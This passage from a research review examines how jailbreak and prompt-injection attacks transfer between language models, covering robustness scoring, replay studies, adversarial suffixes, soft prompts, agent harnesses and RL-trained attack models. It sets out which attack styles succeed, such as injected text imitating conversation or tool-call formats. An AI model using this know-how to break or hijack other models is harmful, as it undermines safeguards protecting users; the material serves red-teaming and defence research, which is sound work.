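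Overall, A is the hardest target, but B resists planted attacks better. Suppose also that weaknesses are perfectly nested within each kind of attack, so that any attack that beats a more resistant target also beats a less resistant one. Then both typed attacks that beat A also beat B, but only four of the ten planted attacks that beat A do. Half of the 12 attacks that beat A therefore fail on B, although B is beaten twice as often overall. Most of the attacks that beat A are planted, while 20 of the 24 that beat B are typed.

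Even the choice of hardest target depends on the mix of attacks. If the testers had used 400 planted attacks at the same success rates, 42 attacks would have beaten A and 36 would have beaten B, making B the hardest target.

Researchers can represent such cases by giving each model several robustness scores instead of one. An attack's probability of success then depends on a weighted sum of the gaps between its strength and the model's robustness, and the weights show how much the attack tests each kind of robustness.

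### What researchers found when they fitted these models

Since 2025, several groups have fitted such models to safety tests. Most used fixed sets of prompts, which may behave differently from attacks that people develop against a particular model.

A single robustness scale can predict a lot about how often jailbreaks succeed on a model. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent 2,622 prompts to 79 models and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They repeatedly fitted a one-dimensional Rasch model to 50 of the models and used it to predict the success rates of the other 29. With five responses from each of those models, the predictions were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. The error fell to 10.8 points when they also used the raw success rate on those five prompts and a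 measure of how similar the models' answers were. The improvement is only weak evidence for a second dimension, because five responses give a noisy estimate of robustness and almost any extra information would help.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack language models in more than 600 pairings. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve like Rasch's, but as a function of the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets were generally harder to break (R² = 0.83), but the researchers excluded four early Llama models from this calculation because the models were much more robust than their scores predicted. UK AISI found almost no such relation in the 2025 competition, where people wrote the attacks, so capability can't reliably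 substitute for a robustness score.

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one scale to each of six safety benchmarks, and the resulting rankings almost matched those from the raw scores (correlation of at least 0.97). This is little evidence that one scale is enough, because both rankings come from the same responses. A model that passes more items will usually rank higher on both, even if the items measure several different things.

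A better test is whether adding scales to a statistical model helps it predict responses that the researchers set aside. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 81 AI models and 398 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The best statistical model with one scale gave the actual responses a typical probability of 72%, compared with 77% for a model with three scales (geometric means, converted from the published log-loss). The three scales were for direct requests, requests within a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material.

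Much of the improvement from using two scales seems to come from the copyright items, where the result depends largely on whether a model has memorised the text. Without those items, two scales do only slightly better than one, at about 76% compared with 75%. Robustness to direct requests also correlated closely (0.785) with robustness to requests within a longer text, so a single ranking is a decent approximation for ordinary harmful requests.

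It works less well across a broader set of tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared 134 models on eight benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. This is unsurprising, because some of the benchmarks measured truthfulness or penalised models for refusing harmless requests. Their finding that discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark is more relevant to attack suites. On all eight, the data contradicted Rasch's assumption of equal discrimination. If attacks vary as much, those that work best on the hardest target won't always be the best for testing other models.

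The number of dimensions may still be small. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports tests of 11 attacks, some of which altered the model itself, on 65 models trained to suppress dangerous biology knowledge. Three dimensions explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks restored that knowledge. In a separate jailbreak test of nine models, three dimensions explained 96%, though a high figure is expected with so few models. All the models were versions of Llama 3 8B, so models from different developers may well vary in more ways.

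### Applying the test to the 2026 competition

The 2026 replays allow a rough comparison of P(W|S) with P(W). The comparison below uses figures that Dziemian and colleagues published, but it is not one of their results.

About 67 of the 2,679 replayed attacks worked on Opus, and about 1,420 worked on Qwen. Even if all 67 had also worked on Qwen, only 4.7% of the attacks that worked on Qwen would have worked on Opus. Transfer from Qwen to Opus was therefore bound to be low in these replays, whatever flaws the two models share.

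To look for a real relation, the success rate of the 44 attacks from Opus has to be set against each target's average for the whole collection. The last column divides both ends of the range for attacks from Opus (44–81%) by the target's average:

| Target model | Success of all replayed attacks | Attacks from Opus compared with this average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% | 0.8–1.5 times |
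| Nova 1 Premier | 51% | 0.9–1.6 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 1.0–1.8 times |
| Kimi K2, thinking off | 35% | 1.3–2.3 times |
| Kimi K2, thinking on | 30% | 1.5–2.7 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 2.8–5.1 times |

For Qwen, Nova and Gemini 2.5 Pro, these ranges are compatible with no rise. Attacks from Opus often worked on these models, but so did attacks in general. On Kimi K2 and especially Gemini 3 Pro, attacks from Opus clearly did better than average. The confidence interval for the 44% minimum starts at about 30%, which is still nearly twice Gemini 3 Pro's average.

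Comparing different sources on the same target also avoids the arithmetic problem. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least 44% of the attacks from Opus succeeded, compared with 1% of those from Qwen. Sonnet's own success rate can't explain this difference, but the developer it shares with Opus might.

However, the organisers sampled the replayed collection by source instead of using a common pool like the 1,000 attacks in the example. The averages therefore depend on how many attacks each source supplied. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 and Opus only 44. The Claude, GPT and Grok models together supplied 30% of the collection, but would have supplied 46% if every source had contributed equally. Attacks from these more robust models generally transfer better, so equal contributions would probably have raised the averages and made the Opus attacks' advantage look smaller.

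The averages for most targets also include attacks first found on the target itself. If 70% of the attacks first found on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on it again, its average for attacks from other models would be about 41%, compared with 45% for all attacks. Gemini 3 Pro's average doesn't have this problem because none of the attacks were first found on that model.

Differences between scenarios are a more serious problem, even for Gemini 3 Pro. Participants broke Opus in only a few scenarios, and most models may be easy to attack in those. If Gemini 3 Pro also failed about 44% of the time against attacks from other sources in those scenarios, the scenarios could explain its apparent rise. UK AISI and CAISI have the full competition data and could check this by comparing attacks that broke Opus with other attacks in the same scenarios.

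## Replaying fixed attack collections on many language models

In both competitions, participants could reuse an attack from one model on the next, so the replay results partly reflect which attacks people had already tried on several models. Researchers can avoid this by running one fixed collection of attacks on every model. Such studies have mostly tested a rival to the hardest-target idea, namely that attacks transfer between similar models regardless of which is harder to break.

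### Likeness between models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models came from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from each model, or about two million responses in total.

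Another language model scored every response from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a fully helpful answer to the harmful request). From the ten scores, *q*₁ to *q*₁₀, the researchers computed two measures of how well an attack worked on a model:

strength = (*q*₁ + … + *q*₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of *q*₁, …, *q*₁₀.

An attack that scored 0.9 once and 0 nine times would have a strength of only 0.09 but a success of 0.9. The researchers counted an attack as successful on a target if its best score was at least 0.5, so one such score in ten was enough. Responses to the same input varied a lot, and for nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

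To measure likeness, Angell and colleagues gave each model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they then found the 100 other instructions with the closest internal states. Two models are similar if they group the instructions in the same way:

similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model.

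If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every instruction, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. The instructions were harmless so that the measure wouldn't just reflect a shared tendency to refuse.

Finally, the researchers checked how well an attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. They used a standard measure, AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A target that is easy to break doesn't raise AUROC by itself, so the measure avoids the arithmetic problem with raw transfer rates.

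When two models were highly similar, an attack's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also had high AUROC values, possibly because some of the 33 strategies fail on nearly every model, which makes results on any two models look related. The link between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of those. They form 15 pairs, four of which are within the same family.

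These results can't show whether attack strength on harder models better predicts success on other models. The study's 380 pairs count each pair of models twice, once in each direction. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the researchers averaged the two AUROC values, which leaves 190 distinct results. If strength on a hard model predicted success on an easy one much better than the reverse, the average would hide the difference. The appendix doesn't report the two directions separately.

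Strength as defined here also depends on the source model. An attack that scores 0.8 on a well-defended model is probably better than one that scores 0.8 on a poorly defended model. The finding that strong attacks transfer more is therefore compatible with the hardest-target claim, but the researchers never compared equally strong attacks from hard and easy sources.

Two models' similarity and their robustness ranks may both affect how well attacks transfer between them. A symmetric measure of similarity can't explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. But success on one model raises an attack's chance of success on the other by the same factor in both directions. Similarity could determine that factor, while each model's robustness determines how often attacks succeed on it overall.

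### Making a source more like its target

Similar models often share a developer and training data, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore made some source models more like their targets and checked whether transfer improved. They used distillation, training each source to copy its target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data included none of the target's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks, but it did include 5,120 of the source's own refusals, to preserve its safeguards.

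The researchers did this for three pairs of models from different families. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters copied a Gemma model with 27 billion, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Attacks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target in all three pairs, including both the existing collection and new attacks that the researchers computed against the retrained source.

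This is the best evidence that likeness itself matters, although it covers only three pairs and one way of training. Training on thousands of refusals may also have made the source harder to break, in which case the attacks that still beat it would have been better in general. Rank rather than likeness would then explain part of the improvement. A source trained only on the refusals would have separated the two effects.

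Similarity between models can also help an attacker choose among known methods. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes an attacker who learns which jailbreaks work on an accessible stand-in model and then uses them on the real target. Across 15 target models, choices learned on small models transferred well to larger models of the same family. In the 2025 competition, models of the same family also shared weaknesses.

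### Do harder sources give better attacks?

Few studies directly compare hard and easy sources, and several results that look like evidence for hard sources have a simpler explanation. *SoK* (2026) reports on attacks built against four source models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, and tried on three open-weight target models. With three of the attack methods, the prompts succeeded more often on average on the targets than on the sources. The paper suggests that this happens when the source is more capable or more safety-aware than the target.

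That may be true, but the comparison mostly shows that the targets were easier to break. To find out whether the strong source produced better attacks, researchers have to test attacks from different sources on the same target.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, reports a result closer to this, though for models that are now several generations old. It describes experiments with PAIR, a program that writes jailbreaks in ordinary language. Jailbreaks that PAIR developed against GPT-4 transferred well to GPT-3.5, Gemini and Vicuna, an early open chatbot. Among attacks developed against Vicuna, PAIR's prompts transferred better than computed strings of text to every model except GPT-3.5. The thesis attributes this to the prompts' meaning, because a prompt that makes sense to a reader can exploit something that many models learned from similar training data.

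### Computed attacks and safety training

The computed strings in that comparison are usually called suffixes or triggers. A program with access to a model's internals keeps changing a short piece of text until the model tends to answer harmful requests that have the text attached. The final text is often nonsense. In 2023 researchers reported that such triggers transferred widely, even to commercial models. Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated part of that work in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) and got similar results on the same models, but transfer mostly disappeared when they tested a wider range of models.

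They used 13 open models from 2023 and 2024. Six had been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). The others had mostly learned by copying example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Triggers computed on sources that the 2023 researchers recommended worked on some of the fine-tuned models, but the average increase in the share of harmful answers was close to zero on the six preference-trained models. Two other attack methods also transferred inconsistently and did especially badly on these six.

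Meade and colleagues next computed triggers against the preference-trained models themselves, which is close to the hardest-target recipe. They tried each of the six models alone and three pairs. None of these nine sources gave triggers that transferred consistently. Triggers didn't transfer even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the program had mostly failed to break the source models. Triggers computed against the larger Llama 2 model raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. The researchers tried every trigger on the other models, including those that had failed on their source, so their figures are not transfer rates in the usual sense and give little indication of how far a successful attack on a hard model would transfer. The results count against the economy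 reading, since up to 24 hours of computing per trigger on the hard models produced hardly anything worth reusing.

Safety training seems to have made a large difference. After 100 search steps, triggers had raised the rate of harmful answers by at least 40 points on most of the fine-tuned models the researchers examined, but had no effect on two preference-trained ones. One fine-tuned model, trained on answers from Llama 2's chat version, refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as that version did but was far easier to break with a trigger. Two models can therefore look similarly safe in an ordinary test but differ greatly under attack. Preference training isn't the whole explanation, however, because a preference-trained model with only 1.3 billion parameters was about as vulnerable as its fine-tuned counterpart.

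Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the models' internal states. They computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. For each model they also computed a "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. On all four models, suffixes that pushed the internal state further away from refusal were more likely to work on requests they hadn't been made for.

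To check whether the push causes success, the researchers changed the search program to favour suffixes with a larger push. On a small Llama 3.2 model, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, though the two most extreme settings lowered it. The push is evidently part of what makes the attacks succeed, but making it larger doesn't always help.

Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on a Qwen model than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2, which they describe as the more aligned of the two. This agrees with the hardest-target claim, but Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to break with suffixes made for other requests, so suffixes from almost any source might have done better on Qwen than on Llama 3.2. Testing the suffixes they had from the other two models on Qwen would have shown whether Llama 3.2's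 were unusually good. Llama 3.2 was the smallest of the four models, so its robustness can't be due to size.

### Why some attacks can't transfer

A different kind of computed attack changes a model's internal numbers instead of its input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks on internal representations usually can't. Their simplest example has two models that always give the same output but store information differently. The first turns an input *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*) and computes its output as

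*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*),

where *w* is a list of weights. The second stores a rotated version of the same numbers, *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*), and uses the adjusted weights *Q*ᵀ*w*. The rotation cancels out, so both models give the same output for every input. Any change to the input that fools one therefore fools the other.

If an attacker adds a list of numbers δ directly to the internal representation, the first model's output changes by *w* · δ but the second's changes by *w* · (*Q*δ). If the rotation is random and the representation has *H* dimensions, the most damaging change to the first model has an effect on the second that is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√*H* of the original. For *H* = 4,096, a common size in models with about 8 billion parameters, that is around 1.6%.

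Experiments with language models gave a similar result. The researchers computed "soft prompts", lists of numbers fed into a model in place of the usual word representations. Soft prompts that broke one model almost never worked on an independently developed one. They did work across 13 versions of a single Llama model, made by further training on three datasets, because those versions still had nearly the same internal representations.

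Meade and colleagues found little transfer with text triggers, which is compatible with the mathematical example, where text attacks can transfer. The models in that example give identical outputs for every input, whereas safety training makes real models differ most on the inputs that attackers care about. Gupta and colleagues computed text suffixes against pairs of image-and-text models and tried them on 14 others. The same suffix could succeed from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the target. There was some sign that it worked better on models built on the same underlying language model.

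### The same attack in different software

Replays with AI agents add a further complication, because the software around the model can affect the result. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models with 56 planted attacks in 40 computing tasks, such as fixing code or setting up a server. All the agents first used the same simple software, which lets a model run one command at a time. The researchers then took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents. They kept the model, the task and the attack the same, but only 102 attacks (22.4%) succeeded again:

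| Model | New software | Original attack success rate | Cases replayed | Succeeded again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Claude Code | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Code | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Codex CLI | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Codex CLI | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% |

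Some of these attacks would probably also have failed if the researchers had rerun them in the original software. Without knowing how many, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the new software. The drop is still large enough that a transfer matrix measured with one kind of agent may not hold for another.

The researchers point out that the models' original vulnerability didn't reliably predict how many attacks survived. In Claude Code, for example, attacks on Haiku survived more often than attacks on GPT-4o mini, although Haiku had been much harder to break. This is weak support at best for the hardest-target claim, because only seven of Haiku's 25 attacks survived and the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

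The main INFUSE results also show how easily testers could misidentify the hardest target. When a language model judged the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2%. But a spending limit had cut many of Sonnet's runs short, and the researchers warn against treating the figure as evidence of robustness. Automatic checks for actual damage put Sonnet's rate at 11.4% and GPT-5 Nano's at 5.6%, the lowest by that measure.

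### Two unrelated models with the same weak spots

The replay that best separates rank from other explanations comes from *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a study of a defence. It took realistic attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant by sending it messages. The 461,640 submissions included 2,018 different texts that had fully succeeded. Some had beaten more than one level of the contest, so the replay had 2,052 attempts.

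Without the new defence, 128 of these attempts (6.2%) succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 117 of 1,537 (7.6%) succeeded on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Neither model had been a target in the contest. Both rates are low for attacks that had all worked before, but this is not unusual for the collection. Russinovich found 307 cases in which a team had sent a successful text unchanged to the contest's other model under the same defence, and the text worked again in only 44 of them (14.3%).

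The few attacks that worked on the new models were largely the same for both. Of the 1,537 attempts made on both models, 105 succeeded on gpt-oss and 117 on Qwen. Sixty-two succeeded on both, which is 59% of those that beat gpt-oss. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, only about eight (105 × 117 / 1,537) would have succeeded on both.

The two models were about equally hard to break and came from different developers, so neither rank nor a shared developer can explain this overlap. The type of attack explains some of it. More than 90% of the successes on each model came from texts that imitated the format of a conversation or a tool call, so that the attacker's words seemed to come from someone with authority. These attacks succeeded 10–30% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for encoded or otherwise disguised texts.

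Attack type can't be the whole explanation, though. If an attack's chance of beating Qwen depended only on its type, and no type succeeded more than 30% of the time, at most about 32 of the 105 attacks that beat gpt-oss should also have beaten Qwen. Nearly twice that many did. The rest could be due to differences in how well people wrote the attacks or how hard the contest levels were, or to a more specific weakness that both models share.

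Most of the successful texts in the contest were disguised, because the disguise helped them get past the contest's detectors. The disguise was useless on models without those detectors, so choosing the hardest target by its complete set of safeguards may produce attacks that are specific to those safeguards.

The low overall rates don't show that the new models were safe from these attacks in general, because the contest's scenario included instructions telling the assistant to ignore commands in emails. When Russinovich removed those instructions in a test of 256 attempts, the success rate on gpt-oss rose from 7.0% to 25.4%.

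### Attacks that weaker models can't follow

Some attacks fail on a weaker model because it lacks an ability the attack depends on, as seems to have happened with images in *TreeTeaming*. In the simplest example, a stronger model may answer a harmful request written in a cipher that the weaker model can't read.

The idea goes back to a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt on how safety training fails. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) explains that one of the two problems identified in the 2023 paper was "mismatched generalization". A model learns its general abilities from a huge range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can understand some requests that its safety training never covered. By this reasoning, new abilities can create new weaknesses unless safety training is extended to cover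 them.

More recent measurements confirm that current and recent models differ in reading ability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports how well Claude models answered difficult science questions inside various jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode at least four ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Across three models, decoding success correlated strongly with answer quality (r = 0.793). Complex ciphers harmed the less capable models' answers most, while role-play jailbreaks reduced the more capable models' accuracy only slightly.

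Those questions were harmless, so the results show whether a model can give a useful answer under a jailbreak, not how often its safeguards fail. The difference matters when measuring transfer, because a judge that only looks for refusals will count an attack as successful even if Haiku replies to an encoded request with confused text. Angell and colleagues used a judge that also required a useful answer, and their collection included encoded requests. Some of their smallest models may have resisted attacks only because they couldn't read them or give a useful answer. That could be another reason similarity predicted transfer better among the larger models.

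A jailbreak generated against a large model can also work on a far less capable one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a single prompt, generated against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, that also worked on a model with 125 million, which is 560 times smaller.

Attacks that need a capable target are clear exceptions to nested weaknesses, but the weaker model's protection may be temporary. If its developer improves its reading ability without extending its safety training, an attack that used to fail could start to work. In the LLMail-Inject replay, however, gpt-oss evidently understood most of the attacks that failed. In 73% of the failed attempts that Russinovich analysed, it quoted the attacker's request while declining it.

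## Attack models trained against one target

In the competitions, participants decided which models to attack and when, and most of the replay studies used attacks that already existed. Neither kind of evidence shows what a tester would gain by putting the same effort into a hard target instead of an easy one. Training attack models comes closer to testing this. Researchers choose one target, reward a language model when its attacks on that target succeed, and then let it attack other models. They can train identical copies against different targets for the same number of steps, and nobody carries attacks over from one model to the next.

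An attack model also writes new attacks each time it is used, rather than replaying a fixed text, and in a conversation it can adjust them to the target's answers. Its success on a new target is therefore closer to the strategy reuse that *TreeTeaming* measured than to the transfer rate of a fixed text.

### How an attack model learns

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), works by comparison. The attack model makes several attempts at the same harmful request, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the target's responses. The training program then calculates how far each attempt's score lies above or below the rest of its group:

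advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The attack model learns only from differences within a group, so if every attempt fails equally badly, it learns nothing from that group.

### Three training targets compared

*Not All Turns Matter*, by He, Wen and colleagues (2026), provides the most useful comparison of training targets. Their method, TRACE, trains a small 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to attack in conversations of up to five turns. They trained it on 520 harmful requests and tested it on 414 requests from three other benchmarks. The success rates below are the share of requests for which one conversation produced a harmful answer, averaged over the three benchmarks.

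Before any training, the attack model succeeded 43% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B, 23% against Llama 3.1 8B and 21% against gpt-oss-20b. Qwen was the easiest target, and the other two were about equally hard.

He and colleagues report how often each trained attack model succeeded on the models it hadn't trained on. The average was 42% after training on Qwen, 72% after training on gpt-oss and 69% after training on Llama. They conclude that targets with stronger safeguards give more informative feedback. But each average covers a different pair of models, and the results for individual targets are much less dramatic:

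| Trained on | Success on Qwen | Success on gpt-oss | Success on Llama | Average on models not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 21% | 23% | – |
| Qwen | 91% | 43% | 41% | 42% |
| gpt-oss | 87% | 80% | 57% | 72% |
| Llama | 87% | 51% | 78% | 69% |
| gpt-oss and Llama | 90% | 84% | 87% | 90% |

(In the last row, the published table appears to swap the averages for training targets and for other models. The individual results and the paper's text agree on 90% for Qwen.)

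The averages overstate the advantage of training on a hard target. For attack models trained on Llama or gpt-oss, the average includes results on Qwen, which is easy to break, while the attack model trained on Qwen was tested on both hard targets. It is fairer to compare two attack models on the same target, one that neither was trained on. On Llama, the model trained on gpt-oss scored 57% and the one trained on Qwen scored 41%. On gpt-oss, the model trained on Llama scored 51% and the one trained on Qwen scored 43%. Measured this way, the advantage of training on the harder target is 16 points on Llama and 8 on gpt-oss, instead of about 30.

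Even so, the harder source did better both times, and few of the replay studies made this comparison at all.

Much of the remaining asymmetry in the table is the same arithmetic that makes transfer rates unequal. Training on Qwen doubled the success rate on gpt-oss, from 21% to 43%. Training on gpt-oss doubled the success rate on Qwen, from 43% to 87%. A reader who saw only the 43% and the 87% would think that skill passes far more easily from the hard model to the easy one, but the improvement was the same in both directions. (On Qwen there was little room for more, since even 100% would be only 2.3 times the untrained rate.)

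Training transferred better between the two hard targets, where training on either one multiplied the success rate on the other by about 2.5. But training on one was still poor preparation for attacking the other. The attack model trained on gpt-oss succeeded 57% of the time on Llama, compared with 78% for the model trained on Llama. The model trained on Llama succeeded 51% of the time on gpt-oss, compared with 80% for the model trained on gpt-oss.

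The two models may be hard to attack in different ways. In the same study, three methods that attack with single messages succeeded 2–5% of the time on gpt-oss but 20–51% on Llama. ActorAttack, which spreads an attack over a conversation, did about equally well on both (35% and 37%). This is a real example of the problem with a single robustness ranking, since gpt-oss is clearly the hardest target for some attacks but roughly tied with Llama for others.

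An 8-point advantage is also small compared with the noise. The study's confidence intervals for single benchmarks extend 3 to 10 points either way, and they don't account for differences between training runs. A second attack model trained on Llama might have behaved differently. Another weakness is that the classifier that scored these tests also supplied the training rewards. When GPT-4o did the scoring instead, the attack model trained on both hard targets had a success rate of 69% on Llama, down from 87%.

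### Tuning to one target's refusals

A single change to the training rewards affected transfer more than the choice of target did. TRACE can add a small penalty each time the training target refuses. In a separate test, He and colleagues trained attack models with and without it:

| Trained on | Tried on | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Same model | 88.5% | 92.1% |
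| Qwen2.5 7B | gpt-oss-20b | 66.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Same model | 76.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% | 31.2% |

The penalty raised success on the training target by 4 to 7 points and cut success on other models by 21 to 39 points. The researchers attribute this to the attack model learning exactly where its own target starts refusing, since other models start refusing at different points. They recommend the penalty for attacking a single known model and advise against it when attacks have to transfer.

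This complicates the comparison of sources. The attack model trained on Qwen in that comparison has the same results on Qwen as the version with the penalty, but it is unclear whether the penalty also applied to the models trained on gpt-oss and Llama. Without the penalty, training on Qwen gave 66% on gpt-oss, well above the 51% from training on Llama. If the rewards differed between the rows, that difference could explain the whole advantage of the hard sources or hide a larger one. The direction of the source effect in TRACE is therefore uncertain, even though the headline averages look decisive.

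Human testers may face the same penalty. People who spend weeks on one model presumably learn where it refuses, and some of what they learn may not help against other models. A hard target that refuses often would give them more of this feedback than an easy one.

### The best source can depend on the goal

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) also varied the training target in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, with less clear results. They wanted an attack model that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language, such as getting a model to write malware. They trained Qwen3 8B against three targets (a copy of itself, Gemma 3 12B and Mixtral 8x22B) and tested the resulting attack models on the first two.

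The attack model trained against Gemma did best on the researchers' own selection test and on the goals used in training. It succeeded on 85% of attempts at those goals, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On new goals it succeeded only 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model and 38% for the attack model trained against Qwen3.

The scoring may explain some of this. A language model judged the familiar goals, while programs that check for specific signs of success judged the new ones. Every attack scored zero on a few of the new goals because the attack model's instructions no longer matched what the program checked for. The averages also mix each attack model's results on its own training target with its results on another model, so they don't measure transfer alone.

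Padmakumar and colleagues saw one sign of asymmetry on familiar goals, where attack models trained on other targets transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen3. That would make sense if Gemma were the harder target, but the pattern didn't extend to new goals.

The drop from 85% to 29% matters more for the coverage interpretation than any difference between sources. Success on some new goals peaked early in training and then declined, and the researchers suggest the attack model may have overfitted to the practised goals. An attack model seems to get good at finding the kinds of weakness it is rewarded for finding. However well testers chose the target, they would have to reward the model for finding other kinds too if they wanted to learn about them.

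### Training on several targets

If an attack model overfits to one target, an obvious remedy is to train it on more than one. When TRACE's attack model was trained on both gpt-oss and Llama, it succeeded 84% of the time on gpt-oss, 87% on Llama, and 90% on Qwen, which it had never attacked in training. Training on either hard target alone had already given 87% on Qwen, so training on both added only three percentage points.

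Results on commercial models are better evidence for joint training. The jointly trained attack model succeeded on 80% of requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 78% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though its training included no Google models. An attack model trained against Google's open model Gemma 3 27B reached 69% and 70%. Neither attack model had the refusal penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the improvement over training against gpt-oss alone was smaller (75% compared with 71%).

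He and colleagues credit both the strength and the diversity of the two training targets. Their experiment can't separate the two factors because they never paired a hard target with Qwen. Such a pair might have worked just as well, in which case variety among the targets would matter more than how hard they are.

The jointly trained attack model also did about as well on its training targets as three attack models that each specialised in one target. With GPT-4o as judge, the joint model succeeded 78% of the time, compared with an average of 81% for the specialists. With the original judge, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 85%. This makes a single joint model a practical choice for a tester who has to check many models.

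### Too little feedback from very hard targets

The targets in these experiments were hard only by the standards of small open models. A much harder target is a problem for training because, under the advantage formula, the attack model learns nothing about what works from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)^8. The untrained attack model succeeded about 21% of the time on gpt-oss, so roughly 15% of groups would contain only failures. At the 0.5% success rate of participants against Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 arena, about 96% would, and nearly all the computing would be wasted.

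Real training is a little more forgiving than this, because judges often give partial scores to partial successes. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also rewarded the quality of the attack itself, so their attack models could learn before their attacks started to succeed. With these extra rewards, a reasoning model that had succeeded on at most 0.5% of requests against GPT-4.1 reached 71–79% after training. But it had failed at first largely because its own safety training often kept it from writing attacks, and the extra rewards could fix that within about ten training steps. They would help much less if the attack model were already writing serious attacks and the target resisted them.

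In the same study, Bullwinkel and colleagues write that they used GPT-4.1 because a relatively strong training target gave more effective and more transferable attacks. They don't present figures for a weaker training target alongside this claim. Their best attack model succeeded 90–91% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 82–93% on three smaller models that it hadn't trained on. The attacks transferred very well, but GPT-4.1 was not an especially hard target. The same attack model had beaten it on about 60% of requests before any training, so it got plenty of feedback from the start.

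When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attack model and a defending model together from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because fending off weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. They describe this mainly as a problem for the defender, which learns little from an opponent that almost never wins. By the same formula, the attack model learns little too. They therefore trained the attack model against a fixed target first, and only then let the defender adapt. They also cite earlier work on prompt injection that eased the shortage of learning signal by taking rewards from several target models, which is a second advantage of joint training.

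For the economy reading, this suggests that the target should be hard enough to make simple attacks fail, but that attacks should still succeed often enough for the attack model to learn from them. Human experts can reason about why an attack failed, so they may be able to use a harder target than a training program can.

### Variety and the hardest training partner

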